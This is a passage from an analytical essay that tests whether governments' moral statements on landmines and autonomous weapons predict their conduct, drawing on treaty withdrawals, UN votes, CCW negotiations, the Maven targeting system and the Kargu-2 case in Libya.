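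This is what we would expect from the earlier threshold. The invasion made mines more useful to Ukraine, and its main supporters were unlikely to punish it severely for using them when one of them was supplying them. Yet the government still chose to invent a legal status for what it was doing. If the treaty had not mattered to the government, it could have used mines without comment, as it largely had until then. The suspension let it keep claiming to respect the law while it broke the rule, and that claim could be useful at home even if no other party accepted it.

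### Why Norway stayed and Lebanon joined

Norway shows that a border with Russia does not by itself lead a state to leave the treaty. When Finland announced its decision to leave in April 2025, the Norwegian foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said that Norway regretted it and would stay. He argued that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them. Norway has also continued to fund the cause. In August 2026 it committed 580 million kroner to protecting civilians from mines and other explosives, including advocacy for the treaty, according to Counter-IED Report.

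Norway may have stayed in the treaty to avoid embarrassment rather than out of moral conviction. It had more invested in the ban than any of its neighbours, since diplomats agreed the treaty's text at a conference in Oslo in 1997 and Norwegian organizations have cleared mines around the world ever since. Leaving would have embarrassed Norway more than it embarrassed Latvia.

But Norway also had less to gain from mines. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and runs through thinly populated Arctic country, while Finland's is more than 1,300. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Poland chose to leave the treaty and its border with Russia is about as short as Norway's, although Poland also borders Belarus, Russia's ally. Conviction and circumstances both favoured Norway staying, and one case can't show which mattered more. No state with Norway's history and Finland's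 border exists for comparison.

Lebanon went further than Norway by joining the treaty in 2026, during an armed conflict. Human Rights Watch (2026) presented this as a reminder to other countries of why such treaties matter. Lebanon's decision also shows that danger does not always make mines more attractive. Much of Lebanon's mine problem consists of minefields that Israel laid in the south, so its experience with mines is mainly of clearing them. The treaty forbids little that such a state wants to do, and joining strengthens its case for clearance aid. Lebanon had stayed out of the treaty for more than 25 years, so a forecast based on that record would have missed the change.

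### The United States outside the treaty

Unlike the states that withdrew, the United States never accepted the legal obligation, but for about thirty years it behaved much like a state that had. Congress suspended exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992. In 1994 President Bill Clinton called at the UN for their eventual elimination, before most of the governments that later signed the ban did. But he refused to sign it in 1997, mainly because the armed forces wanted to keep mines to defend South Korea.

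The only reported American use of antipersonnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. American factories stopped making the mines in the late 1990s. The political scientist Adam Bower takes this kind of restraint as evidence that a treaty can change the behaviour of great powers that reject it, because it changes what other governments regard as acceptable. Bower argues that the United States could refuse to join the treaty but still had to explain its conduct by the members' standard, which was easier when it did not use the mines.

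The main rival explanation is that the United States seldom needed mines. It mostly fought far from home with overwhelming air power, against enemies who were not going to overrun its positions. Events under and after the first Trump administration give this view some support. The administration lifted most of the limits on mine use in January 2020, and there was no reported use between then and June 2022, when President Joe Biden restored them. Either the stigma restrained commanders without any policy to enforce it, or they had no interest in the weapon.

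The war in Ukraine was a harder test, because a partner was losing ground and wanted mines. The administration that had restored the limits on moral grounds broke them within two and a half years. Its moral statement had no legal force to make the reversal difficult. The lobby group Friends Committee on National Legislation had seen this weakness earlier and urged Congress to ban mines by statute, with no geographic exception, and to block transfers to other countries (FCNL, 2021). Congress did not pass such a law.

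In December 2025 a Department of War memorandum defended mines as area-denial weapons and ordered a replacement for the 2022 policy. In November 2026 the United States was still outside the treaty, along with Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. In three decades it had gone from leading the moral case against mines to openly valuing them. Its policy changed direction four times between 2020 and 2025, if the transfers count as one of the changes. Who was president and whether an ally needed mines would have predicted American conduct better than what earlier presidents had said about civilians.

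### How well the three views fit the record

The cheap-talk view fits the humanitarian language very well. All seven of Russia's neighbours accepted the same preamble, and the departing governments kept praising its aims, so those words could not have predicted which state would stay. The view fits less well with how the five left. If breaking the treaty carried no penalty, they could have remained members and prepared to make mines anyway. Instead they put the decision to their parliaments, gave formal notice and waited six months.

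Part of the reason is that no government could hide the production of 15 million mines. A government that is almost certain to be caught will choose a lawful exit over a breach as long as the exit is less embarrassing. The orderly departures therefore show that these governments expected some penalty for breaking the treaty, but not that they expected a large one.

Screening explains both why the ban looked successful for so long and why several states withdrew at about the same time when the threat grew. The states that joined were disproportionately those that had already stopped using mines, and most of them never faced a reason to start again. Von Stein's conclusion about currency rules, that a commitment has little power once the reasons behind it have gone, describes Poland and the Baltic states well.

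It fits Finland less well. Finland's army wanted mines before 2012, so Finland gave up something it valued when it joined the ban, and it did without mines for fourteen years. Membership probably changed what Finland did for at least part of that time.

The landmine ban partly supports the view that commitments bind. It delayed the states that left, because they had no stockpiled mines and had to wait through a notice period. Some will have no new mines until years after they decided they needed them. The penalty for breaking a commitment also depends on who is watching. Rebels who accepted verification and wanted recognition seem to have changed their conduct, but there is no clear sign that governments that reported on themselves did. When the danger grew, though, the governments most exposed to it gave up the commitment, and few of their allies objected strongly.

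The end of the war in Ukraine will allow a cleaner test. Mines will be less useful to Ukraine than they are now, and the treaty will permit it to withdraw. It will still be obliged to destroy the stockpile that it should have finished destroying in 2010. If Ukraine stays in the treaty, resumes its reports and destroys its mines while Russia remains a threat, that will be better evidence of a binding commitment than anything the parties did before 2022. Money may still be part of the reason, because Ukraine will need foreign help to clear its land, and many of the governments that pay for clearance belong to the treaty.

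## Do the words rule anything out? China, Russia and the United States on autonomous weapons

A party to the Mine Ban Treaty that lays an antipersonnel mine has plainly broken its word. No treaty limits autonomous weapons, so an observer must first work out from a government's own statements which weapons it has promised to do without. China, Russia and the United States are three of the largest developers of these weapons, and each has explained its position under the CCW for years.

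### China's five traits

Of the three, only China has asked for a ban. According to *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023), the Chinese delegation called existing law inadequate in 2016 and proposed a treaty like the 1995 protocol that preemptively banned blinding lasers. At the CCW's 2021 review conference, China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, urged countries, especially great powers, to "exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", the South China Morning Post reported.

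In a working paper the following year, China (2022) called the governance of AI security "a common challenge for mankind" and defined unacceptable weapons as those that have five traits at once, a combination it described as "anti-human". China had already presented the same five traits to the CCW expert group in 2018.

To see what this would ban, take a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose its software looks for armoured vehicles and attacks them unless an operator watching a screen presses an abort button. This drone counts as an autonomous weapon because nobody has to approve the attack.

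| Trait | Meaning | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive to kill | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any stage of the task | No, the operator can intervene |
| No way to stop it | Nobody can end the attack once it has started | No, there is an abort button |
| Indiscriminate effects | It kills and maims whatever the conditions or target | No, it looks for armoured vehicles |
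| Uncontrolled evolution | It learns by itself and expands its functions beyond human expectations | No, its software stays the same in flight |

China's proposed ban covers only weapons with all five traits, and the munition has one. If it lost its radio link, so that nobody could abort the attack, it would have three. If it could also rewrite its own software, it would have four. The ban would apply only if it also killed regardless of target, and international humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. In 2025 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with that law. China's proposal would therefore hardly forbid anything that is lawful now. An army would also have little use for a weapon that it could not stop and that might attack its own soldiers.

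The list would have some force if it were changed slightly to ban any lethal weapon with at least one of the other four traits. That would prohibit the munition that had lost its radio link but still allow the one with a working abort button.

Chinese delegates do not accept that their definition is narrow. In interviews quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they said that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. This worry about human control is reasonable, but it does not explain why a weapon without human control should escape the ban if it can tell a tank from a bus.

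For all other autonomous weapons, China proposes regulation that would ensure "appropriate" human involvement. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako argues that this standard fits human supervision of a system better than human approval of each attack. Mako also notes that China supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe", which means after states have agreed on definitions and scope. Because the CCW decides by consensus, China can withhold that agreement indefinitely, so its support for a treaty doesn't commit it to accepting one by any particular date.

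Chinese manufacturers have built the kind of weapons that the proposal would allow. By early 2023, according to Bode and colleagues, loitering munitions such as the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43 could reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets. Exhibitors in Beijing and Zhuhai had shown robots armed with machine guns. China's government anticipated "intelligentised" warfare in its 2019 defence white paper. The team found no published Chinese law against developing fully autonomous weapons.

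None of this contradicts the 2022 paper. The chance of being caught (p in the earlier threshold) would be close to zero even if outsiders could watch every Chinese strike, because a strike with one of these munitions would not count as a breach. Li's call for restraint is broader, but it does not specify how much development would be too much.

Bode and colleagues think China supports a ban mainly out of fear of American technology, since a ban would hold back the United States, which Chinese analysts regard as the leader. If they are right, the support is sincere, but its motive is strategic rather than humanitarian. That would also explain why the Chinese delegation showed little urgency about a treaty at the meetings the researchers attended.

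### The American claim that autonomy spares civilians

The main American argument in Geneva is also a moral one. In 2018 US delegates argued that autonomy in weapons could reduce harm to civilians by making attacks more accurate, and could help armies comply with humanitarian law. They asked states to encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it. Many supporters of new rules accept part of this argument. In the preamble of its 2025 resolution, the General Assembly acknowledged that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances".

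This claim is easier to test than China's because it implies that civilians will suffer less when armies use more autonomy. But a strike can go wrong because the weapon misses or because the army has mistaken a civilian building for a military one, and better accuracy prevents only the misses.

Suppose an army strikes 1,000 targets, and its records wrongly list 20 civilian buildings as military. A weapon that hits its aim point 70% of the time destroys 14 of those buildings, and 300 strikes miss. A weapon that hits 95% of the time destroys 19 of them, but only 50 strikes miss. The more accurate weapon is much safer overall, as the United States argues. Now suppose that AI also finds targets faster, so the army uses the more accurate weapon to strike 5,000, and that 5% of this longer list are civilian buildings wrongly listed as military. The army then destroys about 238 civilian buildings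 and misses with another 250 strikes, so 488 strikes land in the wrong place, compared with 314 for the less accurate weapon and the shorter list.

The Pentagon set out American policy on human control in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Both versions require that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Neither prohibits autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review certain new types before development and again before the armed forces field them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. In 2018 the United States told the CCW that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that no fixed level of judgment suits every situation.

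The directive has more force than a speech, because officials who ignore it disobey an order. But it mostly requires a procedure, and a weapon that passes the review complies with the policy no matter how little its operator has to do. Outsiders seldom see the reviews.

The directive has not slowed spending. In early 2023, Bode and colleagues described the United States as the largest spender on technologies linked to autonomous weapons. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had earmarked more than $2 billion for one programme, AI Next. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after its employees protested, but other companies continued to work with the military.

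The data company Palantir now supplies the Maven targeting system, which US forces used in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute this to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

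Maven helps people choose targets. If a person approved each strike, Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and the strikes did not clearly breach the directive. Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly ran in the system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

The pace of the strikes doesn't show how much judgment people exercised. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 14 teams working around the clock could have spent 20 minutes checking each one. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many teams there were, and the directive sets no minimum time for checking a target.

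Minab bears more directly on the claim about civilians. If the officials' account is right, the armed forces struck a building they had misidentified, a mistake that better accuracy can't prevent. But one strike can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more common. That would require comparing strikes planned with Maven to similar strikes planned without it, and no such comparison is public.

### Russia's open refusal

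Russia has opposed any binding rule on autonomous weapons since the CCW expert group began meeting. It calls existing law "sufficient" and discussion of new rules "premature" because it regards autonomous weapons as a future technology. It therefore wants to keep existing systems out of the talks. Yet Bode and colleagues found that Russian experts cited existing systems as evidence that autonomy makes weapons more precise. If those systems show the benefits of autonomy, they should also be relevant to its dangers.

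Russia also says it is committed to human control, but it would let each state decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control. A government could then call almost any arrangement human control. Russia's commitment is therefore even harder to break than China's, which at least describes a weapon that would be unacceptable.

Like the United States, Russia has argued that autonomous weapons could protect civilians. Its reason is that machines do not make the mistakes human operators do. The war in Ukraine has damaged its credibility on this point. After an attack on the Ukrainian city of Vinnytsia on 14 July 2022, Russia claimed that its "high-precision" Kalibr missiles had hit a meeting of Ukrainian officers. The missiles struck a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians. The attack is a reason to distrust Russia's assurances about precision in that war, but it does not show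 how autonomous weapons would perform, because these were guided missiles.

Russia's use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine is less well documented than its opposition to rules on them. Russia had claimed to use loitering munitions in Syria, but observers described its use of AI in the first year of the invasion as minimal, and its army struggled to operate drones efficiently. In September 2022 the defence ministry set up an AI department, whose head claimed that almost all of Russia's high-precision weapons already included AI. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that AI-assisted weapons, which still involve a person, have since been used in Ukraine. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a treaty, cites media reports that fully autonomous systems have been used there too. Neither statement identifies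 which side used the weapons.

### What the votes added

The General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons give a yearly record of all three governments.

| Vote | For, against, abstaining | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, First Committee | 164–5–8 | Abstained | Against | For |
| 2024, full Assembly | 166–3–15 | Abstained | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
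| 2025, full Assembly | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| October 2026, First Committee | 163–5–9 | Did not vote against | Against | Against |

In 2025 Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea joined Russia and the United States in voting against the resolution. Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained along with China, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The resolution asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing the draft elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", but did not ban any weapon.

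China's vote didn't match its statements, even on this modest request. In its *Working paper* (2025) for a CCW meeting two weeks before the vote, China said it actively supported "all work under the CCW framework". The resolution asked states to finish some of that work, and China abstained. An abstention isn't opposition, but a government that wanted a treaty soon could easily have voted for one.

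The American record changed more. In 2023 the United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained, and the United States is not among them. In 2025 it voted against that year's resolution. The text had not become clearly more demanding, and Stop Killer Robots complained that it no longer required informal consultations, as the 2024 resolution had. The change of president between the two votes explains the switch better. The Pentagon's phrase about human judgment had stayed the same, so anyone relying on it alone would have had no warning of the change.

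Two other votes on the same day in December 2025 show how far the refusal went. Russia and the United States were among only five states to vote against a resolution on military AI that merely arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. A resolution on AI in nuclear command systems went further, demanding that people keep control and oversight of those systems. It passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it, but China, the other nuclear power that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, did not.

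### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

When the CCW's review conference opened on 16 November 2026, supporters of negotiations already had a draft. The Netherlands, which chaired the CCW expert group, had been revising this "rolling text" of possible elements since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states had taken that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

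Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a protocol within 2027, after 25 days of talks (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed a slower timetable in a draft that provided 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

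Opponents had also prepared. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating an instrument without deciding beforehand whether it would be binding. On the eve of the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU* that Russia had announced no position in public, but that diplomats expected it to challenge the right of observers such as the EU to speak. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day.

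| When | Wording under discussion | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Schialer, with the backing of most states |
| Thursday 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | The United States and Russia, as Løvold tells it |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | A compromise whose drafter is not public |
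| Friday night | First a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The pro-treaty majority, to win over Russia and the United States |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The majority, in a further concession |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions | Russia |

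Supporters gave up their main demand, a binding protocol, hours before they gave way on the verb "negotiate", which was the last change. Each concession was meant to secure agreement, but it also left a weaker text for the next round of objections. Schimmelfennig described supporters of EU enlargement using small requests to draw in reluctant governments. In Geneva, the reluctant governments instead gained ground step by step, because a single objection could block a text that most states wanted.

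Løvold openly favours a treaty and was describing closed-door talks, so some of these attributions rest on what delegates said in the corridors, such as that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said only that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Løvold does not describe China as weakening or defending the text. If that is accurate, the one major power that calls for a ban did little to help when a mandate to negotiate one was within reach.

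The verb "elaborate" matters less than the argument over it suggests. When the General Assembly launched talks on a cybercrime treaty in 2019, on Russia's initiative, it set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention, and states adopted one five years later. The word has produced less in the CCW. Under its 2021 mandate, the expert group was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The 2023 mandate called for "a set of elements of an instrument", and the 2026 one calls for the instrument. The group's task has therefore become more definite over five years, which is some progress. But in November the majority lost any promise that the instrument would be binding or would prohibit anything.

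The final wording also left what comes next open to more than one reading, so every government can still describe the process as the one it wanted. Thöni told reporters that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate. Jurist reports that Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for negotiations.

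Earlier conduct was a good guide to this outcome. Three weeks before the conference closed, Russia and the United States were two of only five states to vote against a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations, and they then resisted negotiations. Their claims that autonomy would protect civilians would not have improved a forecast based on that vote.

### Do words follow weapons?

Bode and colleagues think these talks matter less than they seem to, because armies are meanwhile setting norms, or shared understandings of what is appropriate. They argue that engineers and officers build these understandings into a weapon when they decide what it will treat as a target and how much time an operator will have to object. As armies use such weapons repeatedly, the degree of control the weapons allow comes to seem normal, even though no government has announced it.

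Their main evidence comes from air defence systems, which have used automation for decades. An operator often has only a few moments to veto an attack the system recommends. The researchers argue that real control requires an operator to understand how the system reaches its recommendation, know enough about the situation, and be able to question it. Studies of air defence found that operators often did not meet these conditions. Their task had become both smaller and more complicated.

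American diplomacy is the best support for the argument, because the United States did take its standard from its weapons. When it had to explain what appropriate human involvement looked like, it pointed to Phalanx, a ship's gun that tracks and fires at incoming missiles, and to the Aegis air defence system, both already in service.

The rest of the record fits less well with the idea that states' words simply follow their weapons. China listed the same five traits in 2018, in 2022 and through the sessions of 2025, even as its weapons advanced. The traits left so much room that new weapons never required a revision. Russia was already rejecting new rules in 2018, before it had much to defend, and its use of AI in Ukraine was still minimal four years later. The United States switched its vote between 2024 and 2025, when its government changed. In all three cases, what governments said fit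 the weapons they hoped to have, or the politics of whoever was in office, at least as closely as the weapons they already used.

A simpler explanation may be that military ambition drives both what the three states say and the weapons they develop. Bode and colleagues chose these states because they are large developers, so their study includes no government with similar weapons and a different position. Without one, it can't show whether practice influences what states say or whether both have the same cause.

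Researchers also risk circularity if they infer the norm from what armies do, because armies will then always appear to follow it. People's reactions when control is missing would be better evidence. The reports about Minab treat over-reliance on AI as a fault, which suggests that practice had not made light human control acceptable even to the officials who spoke to the press.

The landmine ban also suggests that military practice need not determine what states later accept. Armies had laid antipersonnel mines for decades before 1997, yet most of the world's governments then agreed that doing so was wrong. Bode and colleagues argue that states could write a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, as they did for mines, even without China, Russia and the United States. Practice may therefore set the standard only until states agree on something else. Its influence would be greatest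 on questions the public seldom sees, such as how many seconds an operator has to press a button.

### Whose words were the better guide

As with shallow treaties, a government can keep a promise because it never agreed to give up anything it wanted to do. It therefore helps to ask what would have counted as a breach of each statement.

| Statement | What would contradict it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
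| China wants to ban weapons with all five traits | Fielding a weapon that has all five | No known case |
| The United States requires appropriate human judgment | A strike with less judgment than its own officials consider appropriate | Outsiders cannot tell |
| The United States holds that autonomy can spare civilians | More harm than in comparable strikes without it | Minab disputed, no comparison published |
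| Russia rejects new binding rules | Accepting a mandate for a treaty | Blocked the mandate in 2026 |
| Russia gives priority to strict compliance with humanitarian law | Attacks that break that law | Repeated findings of violations in Ukraine |

China has kept its word, but an observer learns almost nothing from that. Suppose the observer thinks there is an even chance that China will restrain itself in using autonomous weapons. A restrained China would certainly avoid weapons with all five traits, but an unrestrained China would also avoid them, say 98% of the time, because they are of so little use. Seeing China keep its word therefore raises the estimate only from 50% to 50.5%. A promise never to let a machine attack a person without an operator's approval would be more informative. If a restrained China would keep that promise 95% of the time and an unrestrained one 30% of the time,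 seeing it kept would raise the estimate from 50% to 76%.

Russia's statements about a treaty were the most reliable, because it said it would refuse one and it did. Its assurances about humanitarian law were the least reliable, so an observer who rated Russia as simply honest or dishonest would have been wrong about one of the two. The statements probably differed in reliability because they served different purposes. When other states believed Russia would block a treaty, they weakened their proposals in advance, which benefited Russia. Russia also benefited from being believed about civilians, whether or not its assurances were true.

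American statements fall between China's and Russia's. The votes tracked the policy of the government in office, but a vote cast under one president did little to predict policy under the next. The directive has lasted longer because its central word is loose enough to allow almost any weapon. Of the three governments' moral arguments, only the claim that autonomy spares civilians has a fair test that is easy to describe, and the Pentagon holds most of the evidence.

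The CCW expert group's talks in 2027 and 2028 will give China a test it has so far avoided through its wording, because the drafters will have to define the weapons that the instrument covers. If China accepts a definition that a loitering munition could meet, while its forces are buying such munitions, it will have given something up. If it insists on all five traits, the ban it supports will still allow almost everything its manufacturers make.

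## Do states that call for a ban on autonomous weapons buy and use them differently?

China asks for a ban that would barely restrict it. More than a hundred other states also want binding rules on autonomous weapons, and many of them want stricter rules than China does. If states' moral language predicts their conduct, these states should buy and use such weapons differently from states that reject binding rules.

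### Counting the supporters

By September 2026 Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, had recorded 130 states that support a legally binding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites the campaign director's estimate that about a dozen oppose one. *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) counted 127 states for, 12 against and 53 without a clear position in January 2026. *The Political Landscape* (2025), a reference guide from April 2025, counted 129 for, 12 against and 54 without a clear position. Both list the same twelve opponents: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

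Fleck describes the 127 as supporters of a ban, which overstates what many of them have said, because a binding instrument could prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) counted only calls for a ban and found that 30 of the 97 countries that had spoken on the subject wanted one. China was among the 30, although it wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, not their development or production. Comparing 30 with 130 would therefore exaggerate how much opinion has shifted.

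Some of this support took very little effort. Bolivia got onto the 2020 list with a single comment, made in 2015. Other states have spoken mainly through blocs such as the Non-Aligned Movement, whose roughly 125 members have repeatedly called for a treaty.

Support for a binding instrument is weaker among the states that speak most in the talks. Automated Decision Research identified the 26 countries that spoke most at the CCW expert group's March 2026 session. Thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Among those that had taken a side, 62% were in favour, compared with about 92% worldwide. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from the middle of the November 2026 review conference. It is lower than the 130, probably because the 130 is a running total that includes states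 outside the CCW.

States disputed the moral wording itself. When the expert group finished its work in September 2026, its final report no longer mentioned ethical considerations, design or development, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The organization blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening widely supported provisions. Diplomats spent a night removing such wording, so at least some governments seem to have feared that others would build on it later.

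### Supporters with nothing to give up

States that develop these weapons tend to oppose rules on them. In 2020 Human Rights Watch named China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as heavy investors in autonomous weapons, and Australia and Turkey as smaller investors. Six of these eight are among the twelve opponents of binding rules, compared with six of the other 187 countries (about 3%). A state's opposition to binding rules is therefore a fair clue that it is developing the weapons.

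The reverse guess, that a state calling for a ban will not buy or use autonomous weapons, is much less useful. Costa Rica, Kiribati and Liechtenstein co-sponsored the 2025 UN resolution, but like Panama they have no army, so their restraint is little evidence that their diplomatic position affects what they do.

Supporters that have a reason to buy autonomous weapons, or an industry that could make them, provide a better test. Pakistan faces a larger rival, India. Egypt has one of the biggest armies in its region, and Brazil, France and Germany have substantial arms industries. Austria has less need for these weapons, but it has led the diplomatic campaign against them.

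These six states reached their positions in different ways. Stop Killer Robots (2020) records that Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban, in May 2013. It lists France among eight firm opponents of a treaty, but by 2023 France was ready to negotiate measures without settling their legal form. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* lists five of the six among the 42 states that called the draft rules ready for negotiation in September 2025.

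Their reasons differ as well. Austria and Brazil both appealed to human dignity in their submissions to the UN secretary-general, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) groups Austria, France and Germany as states that want to ban some systems and regulate others, but notes that France and Germany focus on whether an operator can intervene. Egypt's reason is taken from Computer Weekly, which drew on the UN's account of the 2023 debate.

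| State | Position | Reason given | Conduct in the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Stop Killer Robots: first to call for a ban, in 2013 | *The Political Landscape*: rules would fulfil the CCW's purposes | Article 36: joined the 42 |
| Egypt | *The Political Landscape*: third to call for a ban | Computer Weekly: people must stay responsible for lethal force | Article 36: not among the 42 |
| Brazil | Human Rights Watch: called for a ban in 2017 | Automated Decision Research: human control protects dignity | Article 36: led the 42 |
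| Austria | Human Rights Watch: called for a ban in 2018 | Automated Decision Research: some ways of targeting people violate their dignity | Stop Killer Robots: tabled the 2025 UN resolution |
| France | Stop Killer Robots: firmly against a treaty in 2020 | Lieber Institute: operators must be able to intervene | Article 36: joined the 42 |
| Germany | *The Political Landscape*: in 2021, rejected weapons entirely without human control | Lieber Institute: operators must be able to intervene | Article 36: joined the 42 |

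### What the six have done about weapons

Germany's position has not stopped it from supplying AI-guided drones. In November 2024 its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, announced that Ukraine would receive 4,000 of them. Their software can steer them to a target after jamming has cut the radio link. Helsing, the German company that makes them, says that a person keeps control of critical decisions. The government that took office in 2021 had rejected only weapons that operate "entirely without human control", so supplying the drones did not contradict its position. As with China's five traits, the condition is so strict that few useful weapons meet it.

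France, which supports binding rules, invited companies in 2022 to design two loitering munitions, one with a range of 5 kilometres and the other of 50, through its procurement agency. Poland, which opposes binding rules, also has a loitering munition, the Warmate, which WB Group makes and exports. On this evidence, the two countries differ little in the kinds of weapons they seek or have. They may differ in how their operators use the drones, but that is much harder to observe.

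Pakistan used drones on a large scale in its brief conflict with India in May 2025. India's government said that 300 to 400 of them crossed the border in one night, and it provisionally identified some as Turkish Songars, which carry a gun and normally have a remote operator. Pakistan also has a strategic reason to want a treaty, since a binding limit would restrain its richer rival more, much as a ban would restrain the United States more than China. India rejects a treaty as premature and has begun investing in autonomous weapons with manufacturers such as Adani, according to *The Political Landscape*.

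Egypt's air force flies armed Chinese Wing Loong drones, which are remotely piloted. Austria ordered 36 Skyranger turrets in 2024 to shoot down drones and aircraft. The order fits Austria's proposal, which would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, prohibit some that target people, and regulate the rest.

None of these purchases contradicts the buyer's stated position, but none of those positions clearly forbade them. Cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, are a harder test because all six states had them when most governments agreed to ban them in 2008. Austria, France and Germany joined the ban and destroyed their stocks. Brazil, Egypt and Pakistan, which have all produced cluster munitions, did not join.

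The three that stayed out were also the first of the six to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Brazil and Egypt defended that call in moral language. France used much less moral language but gave up a weapon it owned. Six states are too few to establish a pattern, and the three Europeans had NATO's protection or friendly neighbours. But the comparison suggests that a state's early and eloquent call to ban a future weapon is a poor guide to whether it will give up one it already has.

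Supporters could also do more without changing their arsenals. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) notes that Article 8 of the CCW lets any party propose a new protocol, and that a negotiating conference must follow if a majority, at least 65 parties, agree. By September 2026, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate. At the November conference they instead sought a mandate by consensus, which one government could block. If no supporter has tried Article 8 when the extended talks end in 2028, an observer should take their stated urgency less seriously. They might still have a good reason to hold back, since a treaty without the main manufacturers would restrain few of the weapons that worry them.

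### What happened with the Kargu-2 in Libya

Even a confirmed strike may not show whether a person chose the target. In March 2021 the UN panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones had pursued the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating convoys the previous year, as forces loyal to the UN-recognised government pushed his troops back. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, as one of the lethal autonomous weapons involved. It wrote that these were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability. Many journalists took this to mean that a machine had hunted people on its own for the first time.

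Özgür Güleryüz, chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. But STM had advertised the drone's machine learning and autonomous flight.

Güleryüz's statement and the panel's could both be true in one sense. An operator could press the button at launch, after which the drone flies out of radio range and picks a vehicle that its software classifies as a target. The disagreement is about whether the operator approved a particular target or only the launch.

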